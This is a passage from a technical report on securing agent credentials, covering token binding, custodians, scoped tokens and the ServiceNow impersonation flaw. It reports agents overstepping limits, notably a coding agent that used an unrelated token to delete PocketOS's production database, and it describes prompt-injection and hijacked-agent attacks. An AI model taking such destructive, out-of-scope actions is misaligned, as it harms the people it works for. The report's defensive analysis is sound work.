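Rotation means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one. An OAuth server can rotate a program's refresh token every time the program uses it. If somebody then presents a cancelled token, two parties must have copies, and the server can cancel the whole connection. This might have exposed the Drift theft early, because Drift and the intruder would sooner or later have presented the same refresh token. An intruder who could still read Salesloft's store could have avoided this detection by copying only the current access tokens.

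Rotating the deployment secrets might have prevented the breach. If the intruder entered AWS with a secret copied from GitHub, as SpecterOps's analysis suggests, replacing that secret before then would have made the copy useless.

Cancelling Drift's tokens ended the known exports, but not until twelve days after they began. The passwords and keys that the intruder had found in the exported data still worked until their owners found and replaced each one. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with an API key had to replace that key themselves. Organisations often fail to replace leaked credentials. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys for GitHub applications that still worked, including some with administrator access.

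Some vendors rotate only the key that encrypts their token store. This does not stop a thief who already has the decrypted tokens, because Salesforce would still accept them.

### Tokens bound to their holder

A bound token works only for a program that can prove it holds a particular private key. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth standard from 2023, does this in four steps:

1. The agent's program generates a private key and a matching public key, and keeps the private one.
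2. When it requests a token, it also sends the public key and proves that it has the private one. The authorisation server writes a hash of the public key into the token.
3. For each request, the program signs a short proof that contains the web address, the type of request, the time, a one-off identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks the signature, and checks that the key behind it matches the hash in the token.

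The two hashes tie the three objects together:

hash in the token = SHA-256(public key)

hash in the proof = SHA-256(access token)

Someone who copies the token cannot sign a proof for it. Copying a proof as well helps little, because each proof is valid only briefly and for one kind of request to one address.

Mutual TLS does the same at the connection level. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. With mutual TLS, the agent's program presents one too, and the token contains a hash of that certificate. Unlike DPoP, this requires the organisation to issue and renew certificates for its agents.

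MWE reports that after the breach, Okta, which sells login services, recommended DPoP and restrictions on the network addresses from which a service accepts requests. Whether DPoP would have stopped the Drift intruder depends on where Salesloft kept the private keys. If they were in the same AWS environment as the tokens, the intruder could have copied both. A hardware module that signs proofs but never releases its keys would have prevented the intruder from copying the keys. The intruder would then have had to make the module sign each request from inside Salesloft's systems, and would have lost access once removed from those systems. For DPoP to work, Salesforce would also have had to require the proofs.

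Restricting the addresses from which tokens can be used is cruder, but it would have seriously hindered the intruder. Most of the intruder's addresses listed by Larsen and colleagues are exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would have blocked those requests. In the ConnectWise case, too, the attacker's requests came from a hosting company instead of the service's usual range. An attacker who can send requests through the vendor's own servers gets around such a rule.

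Neither measure limits what a token's rightful holder can do. If an attacker uses a support ticket to trick the shop's agent into refunding the wrong order, the request still comes from the right server and carries a valid proof. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for a future standard, proposes adding such limits to keys held in hardware. A person signs a mandate stating what the agent may do, and can be asked to approve individual actions.

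### A custodian that uses the secret

A custodian is a separate program that holds a secret, such as a token, and makes the calls that the agent describes. The agent never has the token, so it cannot leak it if hijacked. This matters most for agents that can read files and run commands on the machine where their credentials are stored. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, still describes the handling of secrets in agent software as ad hoc.

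Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built *MiniScope*, a custodian that also checks permissions. It starts with no permissions. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions that covers it and asks the user to approve any that are missing. It then forwards each permitted call with the user's real credentials. In tests using artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, it added 1–6% delay. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked the user to confirm between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop a hijacked agent from making harmful calls within a permission the user has already granted.

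MiniScope would not have helped Drift's customers. It assumes that the agent may be hostile but the custodian of the tokens is safe, whereas the intruder at Salesloft broke into the place where the tokens were kept. Salesloft was in effect already a custodian, since it stored its customers' tokens and made calls with them. Keeping the tokens from the chat model would have protected them from the model but not from an intruder with access to the store. Credentials are concentrated in the same way wherever a platform holds them for its agents, as Microsoft does for its Security Copilot (Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*).

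The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose, covers theft from the custodian as well. The user approves one operation at a time:

1. The agent proposes an exact operation, such as sending a particular message.
2. The user reviews it and signs an approval with a personal authenticator. The approval covers a hash of the operation and a fresh value from the custodian, so nobody can alter it or use it twice.
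3. The approval also carries a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the secret.
4. The custodian checks the approval, decrypts the secret, carries out the operation and returns only the result to the agent.

The third step protects the store. The custodian encrypts the secrets *M* with a key *K*, and then encrypts *K* with a wrapping key *W* that the user's authenticator helps to derive:

stored data = Enc(*K*, *M*) and Wrap(*W*, *K*)

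The custodian does not store *W*, so a copy of its database is useless on its own. If Salesloft had kept its tokens this way, an intruder who copied the store would have got only encrypted data. An intruder who could read the custodian's memory during an operation would still get the secret, unless the custodian ran on hardware that shields its memory.

Having somebody approve each operation is manageable for an assistant that sends a few messages a day, but harder for a sales agent that answers strangers at night and may update hundreds of records. The protocol allows another program to approve in the user's place, but that program needs a key on a server, which an intruder could attack. Yu and colleagues measured less than a millisecond of extra delay per call from the protocol, not counting the wait for a person to approve.

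Splitting up the token store could also limit the damage. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a local broker that makes constrained calls on the agent's behalf. If each Drift customer had kept its own Salesforce token in such a broker, a copy of Salesloft's database would have contained no Salesforce tokens. The intruder might still have sent requests through the brokers from Drift's systems, but each broker could have refused unusual ones. CapSeal is a prototype, and the paper gives an evaluation plan but no results.

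### Attackers' agents that search public code

By late 2026 attackers could use AI agents to find credentials without breaking into a vendor or searching by hand. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing with AI agents, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Such a secret is the application's own password, so an attacker who has it can sign in as the application and act in its owner's account with no user present. Even if the owner cancels the tokens obtained this way, the attacker can request more until the owner replaces the secret.

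*Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, starting on 28 October, Microsoft's researchers saw sign-ins to several organisations' accounts from one internet address, using secrets that were still valid. In one case the attackers took data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, adds that the agent began taking data five minutes after it started searching. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one.

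Monthly or even daily rotation is far too slow for this, so the owner has to keep the secret out of public code. A private key locked in hardware stays out because nobody can paste it into a file. Many organisations still fail to keep their secrets out. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports that roughly 200,000 of those credentials appeared after GitHub had begun blocking uploads of recognisable secrets by default. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public settings files for MCP and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

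Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework and describes it as speeding up work they already did. One of them, Storm-0940, used it in the ConnectWise theft, according to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). Attackers hardly need special tools for finding secrets. Of the roughly 45 attack frameworks like ARTEX that GitGuardian has catalogued, only four include one. The others rely on running commands and fetching web pages. A company's own coding agent can also do this, on machines where its developers keep their keys.

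## A token with too much scope: the PocketOS database deletion of 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent found a token in its user's files and used it to delete the company's live database. Nobody had broken in, and no malicious text had misled the agent.

### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

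PocketOS ran its software on Railway, a hosting company. It had a staging environment, where developers try out changes, and a production environment, which its customers used. The agent belonged to Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described the events a day later:

1. During a routine task in staging, the agent came across a credential that did not match.
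2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database's files.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains.
4. It sent a single request to Railway's API, with the token in the header and the volume's ID in the body. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume.

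The volume held the production database and the backups that Railway stored alongside it. The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

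On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The restoration was apparently complete. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who have never set up backups, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. He does not say which copy the restored data came from. Some later accounts leave out the recovery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the backups as unrecoverable, and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions significant data loss but no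 restoration.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and headlines described its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and can fit a plausible story to a known outcome. The rule it quoted is more informative, because it prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, and did not mention databases or hosting. Even a better-worded rule would only have been more text for the model to read. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits have to be built into the API and the token system.

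### Could the token have been narrower?

Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but this one had access to the whole account, the widest kind available. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice of scope obvious.

Railway's *Public API Reference*, which predates the incident, contradicts Crane on environments and resources. It lists project tokens that work in only one environment of one project. The header that carried the token in the deletion request also fits Railway's version of events. According to an automated reply to veveeavatar in the Railway forum thread *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config*, account and workspace tokens use that header but project tokens do not.

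Crane seems to have been right about operations. Railway sorts its tokens by where they work, and none of the types it lists could change a domain without also being able to delete a volume. His complaint that nothing had warned him is also fair. Most forms don't grant the most access when a field is left empty, but another forum user, jjao, explains in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* that people get an account-wide token by leaving the workspace field blank, and calls this "slightly unintuitive".

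Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access. Railway's *Public API* and Railway's *Scopes and user consent* describe what each one reaches:

| Access | Where it works | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access | No. This is the kind the agent found |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Only if the production database was in another workspace |
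| Project token | One environment in one project | Yes, if issued for staging. Uncertain, if issued for production |
| OAuth | The workspaces or projects the user selects, never above the user's own role | Probably, if it had replaced the token in the file |

A project token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane had made his token to manage domains, and if those domains led to the live service, he would have needed a project token for production, which might also have allowed the deletion. Only a limit on operations would have stopped it for certain. With a staging token, the agent's guess would have been correct, and at worst a test database would have been lost.

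OAuth would have helped mainly because it leaves no long-lived token in a file. Users choose workspaces and projects on the consent page, but one project can contain both staging and production. An agent with OAuth access to that project could therefore still have reached the production database, depending on the permissions the user had granted.

Like the licence that Tymshare gave its compiler, the token covered far more than the job it was meant for.

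### Secrets the agent can read

A coding agent has to read files to do its work, so it can use any token stored in them. Once PocketOS's agent could open the file containing the token, it could delete the production database, whatever its assigned task.

One remedy is to avoid storing tokens on disk. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which instead has the user log in through a browser and pick workspaces and projects. He adds that the server offers only predefined tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This is an overstatement, because an agent can misuse any tool it has, and if it can also run shell commands, it can ignore the MCP server and use an old token that somebody forgot to delete. PocketOS's agent similarly bypassed the dashboard's safeguards by calling the API directly.

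Such access can go unnoticed because it usually does no harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off their agents' approval prompts to save time. Their development environments contained credentials that gave access to production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables there. Both were temporary tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing and did not treat the deletions as security incidents. The case is an anonymised illustration and does not show how common the problem is. But these agents had much the same access as the one at PocketOS, and a different task could have ended much worse.

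Removing tokens from files still leaves the credentials that the agent's runtime supplies. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes a flaw in the software kit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. A researcher at the security company BeyondTrust found that a specially written package name could run commands inside the sandbox, the isolated space where the agent's code runs. If the customer had attached a role to the sandbox, those commands could obtain the role's temporary credentials without leaving the sandbox. Amazon's first fix was incomplete, and it released a second in July 2026.

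*I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that leaked live passwords without any outsider's involvement. It could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the environment variables on the computer. Local MCP servers get their credentials from the same variables. An agent may well find whatever its runtime contains, so those credentials should be as narrow as the task allows.

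### Separate keys for staging and production

PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but its account token worked in both. Separating environments protects production only if the credentials are separate too. An agent on a staging task should have only a staging token. Its requests to production will then fail, even if it doesn't recognise the environment as production.

Two other Railway controls would have done little here. Abdelwahab mentions that administrators can restrict an environment so that ordinary members cannot see its variables or logs, but this would hardly have constrained a token with the founder's own access. Administrators can also switch on a feature called Guardrails, but at the time its only two policies covered public domains and network proxies, and neither prevented anyone from deleting a volume.

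Better models have not eliminated this confusion. In July 2026, the Russian site SecurityLab reported that an agent running on Claude Opus 5, a later model than the one at PocketOS, had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Another agent reportedly erased a television show's finished season weeks before its release, after somebody gave the agent access to the production server (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

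Using separate credentials means issuing, storing and rotating more of them. A developer fixing a fault in the live system may still need production access, though a read-only credential would often be enough.

### Deletion with a waiting period

When someone deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data, and the user could undo the deletion until then. Deletions through the API took effect at once. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays deleting backups.

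Of the controls in this case, the delay would most clearly have saved the database. It works with any token and doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's intentions. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he would have had plenty of time to undo the deletion. A company that shuts for the weekend might miss the window, because a deletion made on Friday afternoon would become permanent on Sunday afternoon and the company wouldn't discover it until Monday.

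The waiting period also may not protect the data if the same token can end the wait early or erase the backups, because an agent trying to clean up may do that too. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) attributes the loss at PocketOS partly to Railway's storage design, which let one call destroy the data and the backups. Crane likewise wants backups kept where deleting the original cannot affect them.

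Many harmful actions cannot be undone. A company can restore a deleted table, but it cannot recall copied customer records, such as those the intruder took in the Drift breach. The shop could hold Ana's refund for a day, though she would probably prefer to get the money sooner.

### What a person approves

Crane also wants confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name would not work on an API, because an agent that can send a request can include the name in it. A message to a phone would work as long as the agent cannot read or answer it. Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to require his approval before it ran commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval at run time in 15 production systems, which makes it one of the most common controls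 in the industry.

In many of these systems, the agent itself writes the description that the user approves. A hijacked agent can describe a harmful command as a harmless one, or push the dangerous part off the screen. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a separate program, a mediator, that intercepts the real command, decodes it and shows the user what it would do. As in the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, the approval covers a hash of the exact command, so the agent cannot swap in another one afterwards. Weng's prototype refused all three such swaps in a small test. Working out what a command does is much harder, so the mediator has a list of trusted tools and marks anything it cannot analyse as uninspectable. Weng tested it on two public collections of commands:

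- Of 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary system tools, it let 10.0% through without a warning. All of them used tools on the trusted list.
- Of 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the tool was not on the list. It would have asked the user about 95.9% of them.

A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more abuse through. Weng considers this trade-off unavoidable for a program that only inspects commands from the outside. The prototype also depends on the agent being unable to run anything without going through the mediator, and ensuring this is the hard part of the engineering. No people took part in the tests.

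Even a perfect mediator might not have saved PocketOS's database. It would have shown a request to Railway to delete a volume with a long ID that didn't indicate the volume was in production. A developer who thought the agent was working on staging could easily have approved the request. Railway knew which environment the volume belonged to, so a confirmation from Railway could have named the environment.

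The effect of a command can also change after approval, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls stale consent. Suppose a supervisor at the shop approves a refund on "Ana's latest order", meaning order 1041, and Ana places another order before the refund runs. The approved command then refunds the wrong order. The paper therefore proposes that people approve the effect, which a wrapper around the agent works out in a dry run. In an example from UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization boundaries*, a teacher approving the publication of a make-up quiz might see the student, the opening and closing times, and a condition that nobody has attempted the quiz yet.

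### Approval by habit

An accurate permission prompt helps only if the user reads it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts, since most commands are harmless. But Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent and, in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

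Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low score for humans. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would do them no harm, and they might have been more careful with their own data. Still, they would have to be far more careful for a person's click to be a reliable safeguard. At Weng's rate of 95.9%, a user would see 50 prompts within about 52 ordinary commands.

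Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers were most careful about letting an agent read secrets, which 21% often approved without close review. They were least careful about access to the internet, outside APIs and connected tools, at 36%. The PocketOS agent took both kinds of action when it read the token and called Railway. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents approved actions without close review more often than the rest (70% against 43%). The answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative, but the results are consistent with Anthropic's experiment.

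People do object when a question is worth their time. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) accordingly recommends sorting actions by whether they can be reversed and how much damage they could do, then blocking the dangerous ones, allowing the low-risk ones automatically and asking a person about the rest. If a deletion can be undone for 48 hours, asking about it is less urgent, which leaves the user more attention for actions that nobody can reverse.

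Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each tool call, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. If the token at PocketOS had lacked permission to delete volumes, the command would have failed no matter who or what had approved it.

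## Roles tied to the wrong person: the ServiceNow impersonation flaw

The token at PocketOS gave the same permissions to anyone who used it. Large organisations usually assign permissions through people's roles instead, and have each program look up the roles of the person it is working for. An agent that follows this rule cannot do more than its user could. But the lookup starts from a name, and in October 2025 a researcher found that ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use for IT support and other internal services, let a stranger supply that name.

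### Users, roles and permissions

Role-based access control consists of three sets and two lists that connect them. The sets are the users *U*, the roles *R* and the permissions *P*. One list, *UA*, records which user holds which role. The other, *PA*, records which role carries which permission. A user may do whatever at least one of their roles permits:

permissions(*u*) = { *p* : for some role *r*, (*u*, *r*) ∈ *UA* and (*r*, *p*) ∈ *PA* }

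Suppose the shop has three employees:

| Role | Permissions | Held by |
|---|---|---|
| Support | read orders, read tickets, issue refunds | Ben, Mira |
| Finance | read orders, export the ledger | Mira |
| Administrator | create accounts, assign roles | Tom |

Mira's permissions are the union of two rows, so she can read orders and tickets, issue refunds and export the ledger. Ben can do all of this except export the ledger. Tom cannot even read an order, although he could give himself the support role and then read them all.

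The scheme saves a lot of work in a larger company. With 200 support clerks and 12 permissions, the shop needs 212 entries (200 in *UA* and 12 in *PA*) instead of 2,400, and it deletes only one entry when a clerk leaves. But *UA*, which is usually an ordinary database table, becomes the most sensitive data in the system, because anyone who can add an entry to it can get every other permission.

### Three ways to give an agent a role

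An agent working for Mira could run with her roles, with a role of its own, or with only what both allow.

An agent that runs with its user's roles can do nothing the user couldn't do. According to Victor Chen, who works at ServiceNow, agents there do this by default, running as a "dynamic user" with the permissions of whoever invoked them. This is risky when the user has broad permissions. If Tom, who can assign roles, gives himself the support role and asks an agent to summarise a ticket, the agent can assign roles too, and the ticket may contain an instruction to do so.

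An agent with its own role has the same permissions whoever uses it. ServiceNow also offers this option, which it calls "AI user". This is easy to review, and it suits customers like Ana, who have no account in the database. But if the agent's role is wider than Ben's, he can use the agent to do things that his own role forbids, as the user at Tymshare did with the compiler. An access list can restrict who starts the agent, but not what the agent does afterwards. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) warns that people often confuse the two.

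The third option is to allow only what every party allows:

effective authority = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

Suppose Mira asks the support agent for a list of the parcels that arrived broken this week. The sets might be:

- user = {read orders, read tickets, issue refunds, export the ledger}
- agent = {read orders, read tickets, issue refunds, change addresses}
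- task = {read orders, read tickets}
- effective authority = {read orders, read tickets}

The agent cannot export the ledger because the shop never gave it that permission, and it cannot change addresses because Mira can't. Both the agent and Mira can normally issue refunds, but the agent can't do so here because making a list of parcels doesn't require it. If a ticket contains an instruction to pay a stranger 100 euros, the call will fail. The permissions needed for the task are the hardest to specify, since an agent may discover what it needs only after it has started.

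ServiceNow applies the first two terms through role masking. An administrator gives the agent a list of approved roles, and the agent runs with only those that the invoking user also holds (ServiceNow, *Role masking in AI agents*, 2026). A workflow, the agents in it and some of their tools can each have such a list. The list on a workflow built for one kind of job comes closest to a task term.

This feature intersects roles, which is cruder than intersecting permissions. If a user held only the finance role and the agent's list contained only support, the agent could not read orders, even though both roles permit it. This error is on the safe side, because any permission from a shared role belongs to both parties. But a shared role grants all its permissions, so an agent that only needs to read tickets can also issue refunds if the administrator has approved the support role.

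The documentation also shows two ways that role limits can stop applying. First, a workflow that runs as an AI user may call an agent that runs as a dynamic user. The "invoking user" is then the AI user, so the agent is no longer limited by the roles of the person who made the request, and only the workflow's access list still restricts that person. Second, role masking depends on a system setting. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* gives the default as on, but if the setting is missing, masking is off and agents inherit all of the user's roles.

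### How a stranger could become an administrator

Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, reported the flaw on 23 October 2025 and named it BodySnatcher. A week later, ServiceNow had fixed it on most of the installations it hosts and sent patches to customers who run their own, according to The Hacker News (2026). MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January 2026 and lists ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the US government's copy of the record, adds no separate assessment.

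The flaw affected ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent. Organisations connect it to services such as Slack, so that employees can order a laptop or report a fault without logging in to ServiceNow. For each message from outside, ServiceNow has to establish which program sent it and which person it came from. The program can prove itself with a fixed secret. To find the person, ServiceNow can use account linking, which matches a user of the outside service to a ServiceNow account. ServiceNow later added connections for AI agents, and these handled both checks badly. AppOmni describes four faults:

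- Every installation had the same secret, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any customer with these connections switched on.
- To link a sender to an account, ServiceNow required only an email address. If the address belonged to an account, the rest of the conversation ran as that account, with no password, second factor or company login.
- An outsider linked in this way could run agents that nobody had deployed for outside use. Administrators generally believed that they had to release an agent to a channel first. In fact, the agent only had to be active and the linked user only had to have the necessary permissions.
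- ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records in any table. One of those tables lists which user holds which role, which is *UA* in the notation above.

The second fault is accepting an email address as proof of identity, which De Ceukelaire exploited when he forged a sender's address to get a customer's chat transcript. An email address identifies an account, but it doesn't prove who typed it, since colleagues and spammers know it too.

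Costello thinks the first two faults would have done little harm on their own. A stranger could have sent the support staff a misleading message in somebody else's name, but the reply would have gone elsewhere. The example agent made the faults much more harmful. In Costello's demonstration, it let an outsider with no account get a new one with the administrator role.

The agent asked for confirmation before it created a record, but it asked in the same conversation, so the impostor could confirm. At PocketOS, Crane wanted confirmation steps that the agent could not complete. Here, the step had to be one that neither the agent nor the impostor could complete, such as a prompt on the real administrator's phone.

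### Correct checks on a false identity

The role check in this attack comes down to one question:

allowed = action ∈ permissions(account linked to the conversation)

If the linked account belongs to an administrator, the set contains the right to assign roles, so the correct answer is yes. Administrators are supposed to have that right, so an auditor who checked every entry in *UA* and *PA* might have found nothing wrong. MITRE's record accurately describes the flaw as letting an outsider "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform".

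The intersection rule would not have stopped the attack as long as the agent could write to every table, because the intersection would still have included everything the administrator could create. If the agent had been able to create only support tickets, the stranger could have done nothing worse than file tickets in the administrator's name. Restricting an agent's permissions therefore limits the damage from a false identity, although it cannot detect one. ServiceNow classified the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the agent's excess permissions but omits the account linking. The linking seems the more serious fault, because it would have exposed the next powerful agent in the same way.

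No exploitation was known when the flaw became public. Red Hot Cyber quotes ServiceNow as saying it was not aware of any use of the flaw against its customers, and on 14 January the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. In July 2026, CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed only two ServiceNow flaws, both patched in 2024 (SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure*), so this one had not been added.

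This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an attack would have been hard to detect. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs do not show whether an impostor started a conversation. An attack before the fix would have looked like an administrator using an agent. To recognise it, an investigator would have had to notice an unfamiliar network address, or a new account with an outside email address.

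By AppOmni's own account, the agent came with an application for AI agents, so ServiceNow installations without that application did not have it. Costello also told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because they all got the agent by default, which conflicts with that account. AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The severity score is high, but AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

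### Linking an outside identity to an account

ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. Costello regards these as fixes for one instance of the problem, because customers may have built their own connections that use the same kind of linking, or equally powerful agents.

A sound link requires proof that the same person controls both accounts. Suppose Ana contacts the shop through a messaging app:

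1. The shop's agent treats her as a stranger and sends her a one-time link to the shop's ordinary login page.
2. Ana logs in there, with a second factor if her account has one.
3. The page shows which messaging account is about to be linked, and she approves.
4. The shop stores the messaging company's permanent ID for her next to customer number 17.
5. When later messages arrive, the shop looks up that ID and ignores any name or email address in the text.

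The third step is easy to leave out. Without it, a fraudster could request a link for his own messaging account and forward it to Ana, who would log in and connect his account to her orders. The permanent ID matters because email addresses can be reassigned, for example to a former employee's successor. OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, identifies people by an issuer and an ID for the same reason.

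AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor whenever an outside account is linked, which would have stopped the attacker from impersonating the user. It warns that changing the setting in ServiceNow is not enough, because the script that creates the link must also perform the check.

Even then, the shop relies on the connection to identify who sent each message. Someone who steals the connection's secret can send messages under Ana's ID, and her second factor won't help because she used it only once, when she created the link. Each connection therefore needs its own secret, which the shop can replace if it leaks. For the riskiest actions, such as changing the bank account that receives refunds, the shop can ask Ana to log in again.

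Unused agents were a risk too, because the ServiceNow flaw let an impostor run any active agent. ServiceNow's administration software marks agents as dormant after 90 days without use, and AppOmni advises customers to disable or delete dormant agents.

### This task, this customer, this hour

Roles can grant too much access even when every identity is correct. Suppose Ben, properly logged in, asks the support agent to look into Ana's order 1041. His role lets him read and refund any order at any time. The agent's role covers the same orders, so restricting the agent to what both roles allow doesn't narrow its access. The shop wants to limit access to this customer and this task, for perhaps an hour, but a role only specifies kinds of operation.

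It could define narrower roles, such as one for refunding customer 17 between two and three o'clock, but this would lead to what engineers call role explosion. With 10,000 customers, three operations and 24 one-hour slots, it would need 720,000 roles, and somebody would have to assign and withdraw them all day.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) start from relation-based access control, in which permissions follow from stored relationships. For example, Ana may view order 1041 because the system has a record that she owns it. To decide on a request, the system searches a graph of such records for a path from the person to the resource. Existing roles fit into this graph as groups, so an organisation can keep them. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, built their version on OpenFGA, an open-source program modelled on Google's authorisation system, Zanzibar.

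They leave the rules for people as they are and add three kinds of object: agents, sessions and scopes. A session is one period of work by an agent. A scope here is an area in which a session may operate, such as a project or department, and has little to do with the scopes on an OAuth token. A user can delegate to an agent, and the delegation can carry a condition such as an expiry time. For each permission on each resource, the new rule is:

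allowed = people allowed before ∪ (agents in scope ∩ delegated agents)

An agent is in scope if it has an active session in the resource's area or in a larger area that contains it. It counts as delegated if someone who is allowed to access the resource has authorised it, either directly or through another agent. In the paper's example, Bob is allowed to view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent also has a session in the engineering scope, so it can view the folder. When the hour is up, or when someone removes the session, the agent no longer meets both conditions and its next request fails.

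The expiry time enforces the hour limit. For the other two limits, the shop could create a scope for each customer, put Ana's orders in hers, and keep a session open there only while the agent works on her request. This is far easier to manage than 720,000 roles because the software can create and delete these records as tasks begin and end.

Ibrahim and Li prove that adding the rule does not change what any person may do. They also prove that whenever an agent gets access, some person has that access, a valid chain of delegation runs from that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in a suitable scope. They describe how this would limit prompt injection when an agent reads a design document containing an instruction to push the project's code into production. The text may influence the agent's reasoning, but the agent has only a delegation for reading documents, so any attempt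 to reach the code fails. If the agent passes the instruction to a second agent that has a delegation for the code, the rule would not prevent the push.

The words "some person" allow a more basic problem. Suppose the shop's agent serves Ana and her neighbour at the same time. Both have delegated to it, and it has a session in each customer's scope. If the agent asks for the neighbour's order 1042 during Ana's conversation, it gets access because the neighbour has delegated to it and it has a session in the neighbour's scope. The agent is again a confused deputy, because the rule checks which agent is asking but not whom it is serving at that moment, and a session record names only the agent. The shop could avoid this by giving the agent a separate identity in each conversation, so that the identity used for Ana never holds a delegation from anybody else.

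To measure how the extra checks affected speed and memory use, Ibrahim and Li generated artificial data resembling Google Drive and Slack, and ran 1,000 operations on each dataset with and without the additions. In the largest Drive case, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 relationships, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, 30% longer than without the additions. The mean more than doubled because some checks were much slower than the rest. Memory use rose by at most 20%. The comparison slightly favours the old rules, since one in five operations in the runs with agents changed the graph, whereas the baseline runs only read it.

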